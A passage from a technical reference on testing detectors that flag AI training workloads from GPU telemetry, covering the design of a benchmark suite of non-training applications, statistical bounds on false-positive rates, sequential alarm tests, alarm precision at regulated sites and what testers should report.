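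Each release of the suite needs a version number and a record of the source code, inputs, compilers, libraries, drivers and sensors. For each new release, the tester should run an unchanged detector on both the old and new versions. If the detector's false-positive rate rises from 2% to 4%, the new version is harder, so a developer's worse score may not mean the detector got worse.

**Replacing applications.** A new version of a program does not always need to be added to the suite. SPEC carried several programs over from its 2000 suite to its 2006 suite, and Phansalkar and colleagues found that the newer versions behaved much like the older ones. The tester can record the new version and compare it with the old one on the features the detector uses. If the versions differ no more than two recordings of the same program made on different days do, the old results are probably still useful.

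Entirely new kinds of work are harder to notice. Karimi and colleagues built a classifier that can label a job's power profile as unknown when it fits no existing group. When unknown profiles become common, the team clusters the data again, and a person inspects any new group before adding it. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024) reports that the classifier identifies unknown profiles with over 85% accuracy. Sites could use a similar classifier to track how much of their work the suite does not cover, and the tester could update the suite when that share passes an agreed limit.

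### An illustrative suite of 40 applications

The suite below is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has built or tested it. It would suit a regulator who wants to use one detector at both supercomputing centres and commercial datacentres. The count for each stratum depends on how much its programs vary and how closely they might resemble training. The counts do not reflect how common the programs are, because the site weights account for that.

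| Stratum | Total | Withheld | Public applications | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid simulations | 6 | 2 | LBM, CloverLeaf, miniWeather, ICON | Many chips repeat regular time steps together |
| Solvers and other codes with global sums | 5 | 2 | SOMA, TeaLeaf, Nek5000 | They use all-reduce, as training does |
| Particle simulations | 4 | 1 | GROMACS, LAMMPS, HACC | They can have both fast and slow cycles |
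| Adjoint codes | 3 | 1 | Two seismic inversion codes | They calculate gradients without a neural network |
| Simulations with fixed networks | 3 | 1 | Neural-network molecular dynamics, a climate model with a cloud network | They run a network without updating its weights |
| Irregular codes | 4 | 1 | miniAMR, XSBench, LSMS | They have changing steps, no steps or long idle gaps |
| AI inference | 5 | 2 | Prompt processing, token generation, image generation | It may be most of the negative work at an AI company |
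| Other commercial work | 3 | 1 | Rendering, data analytics | It keeps GPUs busy in ways that simulations don't |
| Linpack family | 3 | 0 | HPL, HPL-MxP, HPCG | It provides a worst case and covers new clusters |
| Scientific training | 4 | 1 | CosmoFlow, DeepCAM, a weather transformer | It may be exempt from a rule on training |
| **Total** | **40** | **12** | | |

The 33 applications in the first eight strata produce the weighted false-positive rate on the technical question. The three Linpack programs go in the worst-case column. The four scientific training programs count only towards the false-positive rate on the policy question, as exempt training. The tester would also record idle GPUs, as a separate category, and at least one language-model training run, to check that the detector works.

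The public applications include small proxies, such as LBM and miniAMR, and full programs, such as ICON and GROMACS, so a tester can check results from one kind against the other. Some strata are small because few suitable packaged programs exist. For example, none of the benchmark suites described earlier includes a seismic inversion, so the tester would have to prepare one.

With 12 pairwise runs and 12 random runs for each application, the suite needs 960 recordings. At ten minutes each and an average of 21 GPUs, that is about 3,400 GPU-hours, roughly 29 times what Rahman and Tajdari used. Testing a facility meter takes more GPU time because it needs large synchronised jobs. Running one application from each of the ten strata for an hour on 1,000 GPUs would add 10,000 GPU-hours.

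A tester who works mainly with one kind of site should adjust the number of applications of each type. If inference makes up 90% of an AI company's negative workloads, five inference applications would largely determine its estimated false-positive rate, so the suite should include more of them. If money is short, it is better to cut settings than applications, because running the same program again under another setting reveals little about how the detector will classify a program outside the suite.

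## From test runs to an error rate a regulator can use

A detector that flags nothing in a test suite has a measured false-positive rate of zero, but its true rate could be well above zero because the suite may lack the programs the detector would flag. How high the true rate could be depends mainly on how many different applications the tester ran, and much less on how many telemetry windows came from each.

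### What a clean result can show

Suppose a detector has a true false-positive rate of p and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that the detector flags none of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians often shorten this to the "rule of 3", because the answer is close to 3/n. A reading list on the rule from NIST, the US standards institute (2015), includes Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", and work on biometric devices.

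The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 25 non-AI programs ten times each. If a detector flagged none of the 250 recordings, and all were independent, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 1.2%. But ten recordings of the same sorting routine are nearly identical. If the detector either always or never flags a given program, nine of that program's ten recordings add no information, so the effective sample size is 25 and the bound is 11.3%.

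Real programs fall somewhere between these cases. A standard approximation uses the correlation ρ between the results of two recordings of the same program. With k programs and m recordings of each, the number of independent recordings that would carry the same information is:

effective n = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective n for 25 programs × 10 recordings | Upper bound if nothing is flagged |
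|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 25 | 11.3% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number can't exceed 50 however many times the tester records the 25 programs, so the bound can't fall below 5.8%. Recording 50 programs ten times each would lower the bound to 3.2%.

A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every run has the same outcome. The cautious choice is to count programs instead of runs and report an upper bound of 11.3%. That bound holds for any pattern of errors within programs, because for a given average error rate, a clean result is most likely when the detector flags either every run of a program or none of them.

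By the same count, if a detector produced no false positives on the 16 or 19 non-ML workloads in Rahman and Tajdari's collection, the upper bound on its false-positive rate for that kind of work would still be 15% to 17%, even though the collection contains thousands of windows.

Bounding the false-positive rate at 1% takes 299 independent applications with no false positive. One false positive raises the requirement to 473 applications. Good detectors would often fail the 299-application test, because one with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing it without an error. If the 33 applications that set the weighted rate in the illustrative suite were a random sample, they would give a bound of 8.7% at best.

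### A random sample or a chosen one

All of these bounds assume that the tester drew the applications at random from the ones that matter, which isn't true of a hand-picked suite. The bound may be too high for ordinary work if the tester looked for programs that resemble training, or too low if the tester took whatever was easy to compile. No formula can correct for this, because the size of the error depends on the programs the tester left out.

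A regulator with access to a particular site could avoid the problem by sampling its jobs. Suppose the regulator draws 299 jobs at random from a month's log, confirms that none of them was training, and finds that the detector flagged none. The site's false-positive rate per job that month was then below 1%, with 95% confidence. It doesn't matter if 40 of the jobs ran the same program, since that program would account for a similar share of the site's work. (If the log is short and the regulator never draws the same job twice, the bound is slightly cautious.)

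This is much easier than finding 299 applications, but the result covers only one site in one month. A new research project could start the next month with a program nobody has recorded. Someone also has to find out what the sampled jobs were doing, which could mean inspecting private code.

If a site runs only 60 applications and the tester records all of them, the remaining uncertainty comes only from the settings, inputs and days that the tester did not sample. An agreement that required operators to declare all their work could put a verifier in this position.

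### Intervals when the detector flags something

If the detector flags some applications, an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval replaces the simple formula. Its upper end is the highest true rate at which a result as low as the observed one would still be plausible. If the detector flags 1 application out of 25, the observed rate is 4% and the 95% upper bound is 17.6%. If it flags 2, they are 8% and 23.1%.

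The exact interval needs a yes or no for each application, so it doesn't fit a detector that flags 3% of one application's windows and 40% of another's. In that case, the tester can resample by application. For a suite of 25, the tester draws 25 applications at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the recordings of each one drawn. The tester then recalculates the false-positive rate, repeats the draw several thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual windows instead would count thousands of near-copies as separate evidence and make the range far too narrow.

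Resampling fails when the detector flags nothing, because every new sample also contains no flags. On Kimpson's recording of text generation, which had no alarms, resampling gave an interval of 0% to 0% for the fraction of time in alarm, although the recording was too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 alarms an hour. When a test produces no alarms, the tester should use the exact bound instead.

Uncertainty in the threshold is another source of error. Kimpson kept the threshold fixed at 0.629 while resampling the test data, but resampling the runs used to set the threshold gave values from 0.545 to 0.641. A tester certifying one detector with a fixed threshold can ignore this variation, but one claiming that the method would work as well at another site should set the threshold again in each resample.

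**Weighted rates.** Suppose a tester runs the 33 applications and the detector always flags one of the five solvers and never flags any of the other 28 programs. At a site where solvers make up 40% of the non-training work, the estimated rate is:

0.4 × 1/5 + 0.6 × 0/28 = 8%

A simple way to get an upper bound is to calculate one for each group and weight the two bounds. Both must hold at once, so each needs 97.5% confidence to give at least 95% overall. They are 71.6% for the solvers and 12.3% for the rest:

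0.4 × 71.6% + 0.6 × 12.3% = 36%

This method is cautious, because both rates are unlikely to be at their limits together. Resampling applications within each group gives an upper end of 24%, but it assumes that all programs like the other 28 have a rate of zero. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two. Either way, an estimate of 8% from this suite is compatible with a true rate several times higher.

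The tester could narrow the interval most by adding new solvers. Recording each existing solver ten more times would barely help. If the true rates were near 20% for solvers and 0.5% for the rest, the most efficient split for this site would put about four-fifths of the applications in the solver group.

### From windows to runs and days

A regulator investigates jobs or sites, so a rate per window needs converting. If a detector flags a fraction f of windows and errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in m windows is 1 − (1 − f)^m. At 3% per window, an hour of 30-second windows gives:

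1 − 0.97^120 = 97%

The results are very different when errors cluster. The table compares that rule with one that Kimpson uses, which raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged. Every row has the same 3% error rate per window.

| How the flagged windows are spread | Chance of at least one flag in an hour | Chance of a three-of-five alarm in an hour |
|---|---|---|
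| Independently | 97% | At most 3% |
| In bursts of ten windows | About 30% | About 30% |
| All in 3% of programs, which the detector flags throughout | 3% | 3% |

The three-of-five rule is very effective against independent errors but useless against the other two kinds, so a tester can't calculate the benefit of such a rule from the rate per window.

Kimpson's recordings of text generation show how much a false-positive rate can depend on whether it is measured per window or per run. Only 0.6% of windows were flagged, but those five windows included one from each of the five runs. A regulator who treated any flag as an alarm would have had a false-positive rate of 100% per run. The three-of-five rule eliminated these false alarms on the two runs recorded on the test day.

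Overlap between windows weakens the rule. Kimpson's monitor uses five-second windows that start one second apart, so a disturbance lasting a fraction of a second can appear in five consecutive windows and set off an alarm by itself. But the result did not depend much on the exact rule. Under rules ranging from two of three windows to five of five, the monitor raised at most two alarms during text generation and four during 8.35 hours of idle time.

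When the false-alarm rate is measured per hour, the length of the recording limits how low a rate a tester can claim. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises less than one false alarm a day, a tester needs about 72 hours of recording with no false alarms, if alarms start independently. The recording should cover many applications, or the bound will apply only to the few that the tester recorded.

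A verifier may watch a site for months and want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which an ordinary test doesn't allow. Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule that flags a site if it has had too many flagged windows by a fixed time. If windows were independent, with a 1% false-positive rate and 288 windows a day, ten or more flags would occur on fewer than one training-free day in 1,000. The rule raised two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The verifier still has to choose the time in advance, because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

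Their preferred test, which works like a series of bets, avoids this restriction. The verifier starts with one unit of money. For each five-minute window, the verifier calculates p, roughly the share of 5,000 reference windows from simulated inference sites that scored at least as high. The window then multiplies the money by an "e-value":

e = 1 / (2√p)

When the site is like the reference sites, these multipliers average no more than 1, so the bet doesn't favour the verifier. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 leaves the verifier with 71% of its money, and a window with p = 0.01 multiplies the money by 5. By Ville's inequality, a gambler without an advantage has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. The test raises an alarm when the money reaches 1,000 times the starting amount, so its false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% however long the verifier watches.

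Kimpson and colleagues recorded three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. That is a rate of 0.15%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.44%, which is consistent with the 0.1% limit. The interval is fair for their simulation because each day was a separate draw from the same model, but it does not cover programs outside that model.

The guarantee does not hold when errors are correlated across windows. Suppose a site starts a simulation that scores at p = 0.01 in every window. The money grows fivefold every five minutes and passes the threshold of 1,000 after five windows, since 5^5 is 3,125. The test could therefore accuse an innocent site within 25 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes independent windows, and that a real facility might have a background load that persists for weeks.

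A tester can avoid most of these conversions by applying the whole alarm rule to complete runs of many applications and counting the alarms. This takes longer recordings than a test on windows, but it measures the rate a regulator needs without assuming anything about how errors cluster within a run.

### How many alarms a regulator would get

Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs a month, 5 of them training. A detector catches 99% of training and flags 1% of everything else, counted per job. Each month it raises about 5 correct alarms and 100 false ones (1% of 9,995), so under 5% of alarms are correct. In general:

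precision of alarms = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of jobs that are training, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate per job | False alarms a month | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.7% |
| 8.3% | 830 | 0.6% |

The 8.3% rate comes from the earlier example of a site with many solvers and is treated here as a rate per job. If each alarm took an inspector one working day, a 1% rate would occupy about five inspectors full-time and an 8.3% rate about 40.

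Axelsson (2000) described the same problem in network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The detection rate mattered much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with false alarms still at 1 in 100,000, reduced the share of correct alarms only from two-thirds to 58%.

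Axelsson also considered how people respond to alarms. There were no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. The training detector in the table would need a false-positive rate of 0.05% to keep false alarms down to even half of the total. A tester would need to run about 6,000 independent applications with no false positives to demonstrate that rate.

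The problem might be smaller for training detectors than for intrusion detectors, because a verifier can ignore jobs that are too small for the rule to cover, but this depends on the false-positive rate among the larger jobs. If ignoring small jobs removed 9,500 of the jobs and none of the training, a 1% rate would produce only 5 false alarms a month, and half of all alarms would be correct. However, the small jobs are also the easy ones to classify, and many of the 495 non-training jobs that remain could be large synchronised simulations. If the detector flagged 20% of those 495, it would still raise 99 false alarms a month, and fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

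Regulators don't have to act on every alarm at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to responding to each signal or ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alarm would remove many random errors, but a program that the detector always flags would soon trigger a second alarm. Such programs may still take less work to investigate than the table suggests. If three programs cause 100 false alarms, an inspector may need only three full investigations, provided the inspector can confirm that later jobs run the same programs.

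### What testers should report

A regulator can't do any of these calculations from a single percentage. The table shows what a tester could publish instead, with invented entries for the detector that flagged one solver out of five.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of training | Any run that updates a neural network's parameters |
| Threshold and alarm rule | 0.62, fixed before the test; three of five windows |
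| Unit | Complete runs |
| Rate in each stratum | Solvers: 1 of 5 applications; others: 0 of 28 |
| Weighted rate and interval | 8%, upper bound 36%, with solvers at 40% of work |
| Worst entry | Mixed-precision Linpack: 6 of 10 new runs |
| Detection check | 10 of 10 ordinary training runs |
| Hardware and sensors | One GPU model, 1 to 64 chips, current probes |
| Exclusions | Shared nodes; 10% of the site's work fits no stratum |

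The tester should give counts as well as percentages, so that others can calculate their own intervals and apply their own site shares. The tester should also report the measured rate, because it can differ from the target used to set the threshold. For example, Kimpson's target was 5%, but the measured rates on the test day were below 1%. Kimpson also marks some comparisons as exploratory and states which results come from data held back until the end, which helps readers judge how much the analyst could have tuned the method.

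Biometric testing is a useful precedent because it has the same statistical structure, with many samples from few independent people. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) has separate clauses on choosing test subjects, collecting several transactions from one person, test size, uncertainty and reporting results across factors. The 2006 edition, published in Britain by BSI (2006), has an annex on the rule of 3 and the "rule of 30". The rule of 30 requires at least 30 observed errors, which gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within about 30% of the measured rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector tester would need about 3,000 independent applications to observe that many errors.

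The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face readers. Under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a laboratory must test a component on 25 subjects to support a false-accept limit of 1%, and on 245 subjects for a limit of 0.01%. These numbers fit the rule of 3 if each pair of subjects counts as one comparison, since 25 people make 300 pairs and 245 make 29,890. Pairs that share a person aren't fully independent, so this count overstates the evidence. Detector testers can't get extra comparisons by pairing programs, because a false positive involves only one program.

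Under the FIDO rules, up to four fingers from one person may count as different subjects, but the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) required the 245 subjects to include at least 123 different people. A detector standard could similarly require a minimum number of applications and of unrelated code families among them. The 2021 rules use an 80% interval, whose upper end is a 90% bound. This is less strict than the 95% used here, so a test with no false positives would need 230 applications to bound the rate at 1%, compared with 299.

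Some of FIDO's procedures would also transfer. An accredited laboratory runs the test, and its report must document the configurations it tested. At the lower certification levels, the laboratory checks only the 1% limit, while the manufacturer must also document its own claim of 1 in 10,000 or better. A regulator could likewise separate the error rate an independent tester has demonstrated from the one the developer claims.

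Kimpson, citing the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compares an alarm to an anomaly at a nuclear site. An anomaly starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation, because the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. The expected number of false alarms should inform how inspectors interpret each alarm. Inspectors should therefore have the training detector's false-positive rate for the kind of work a site runs, along with the upper bound on that rate, before the first alarm.
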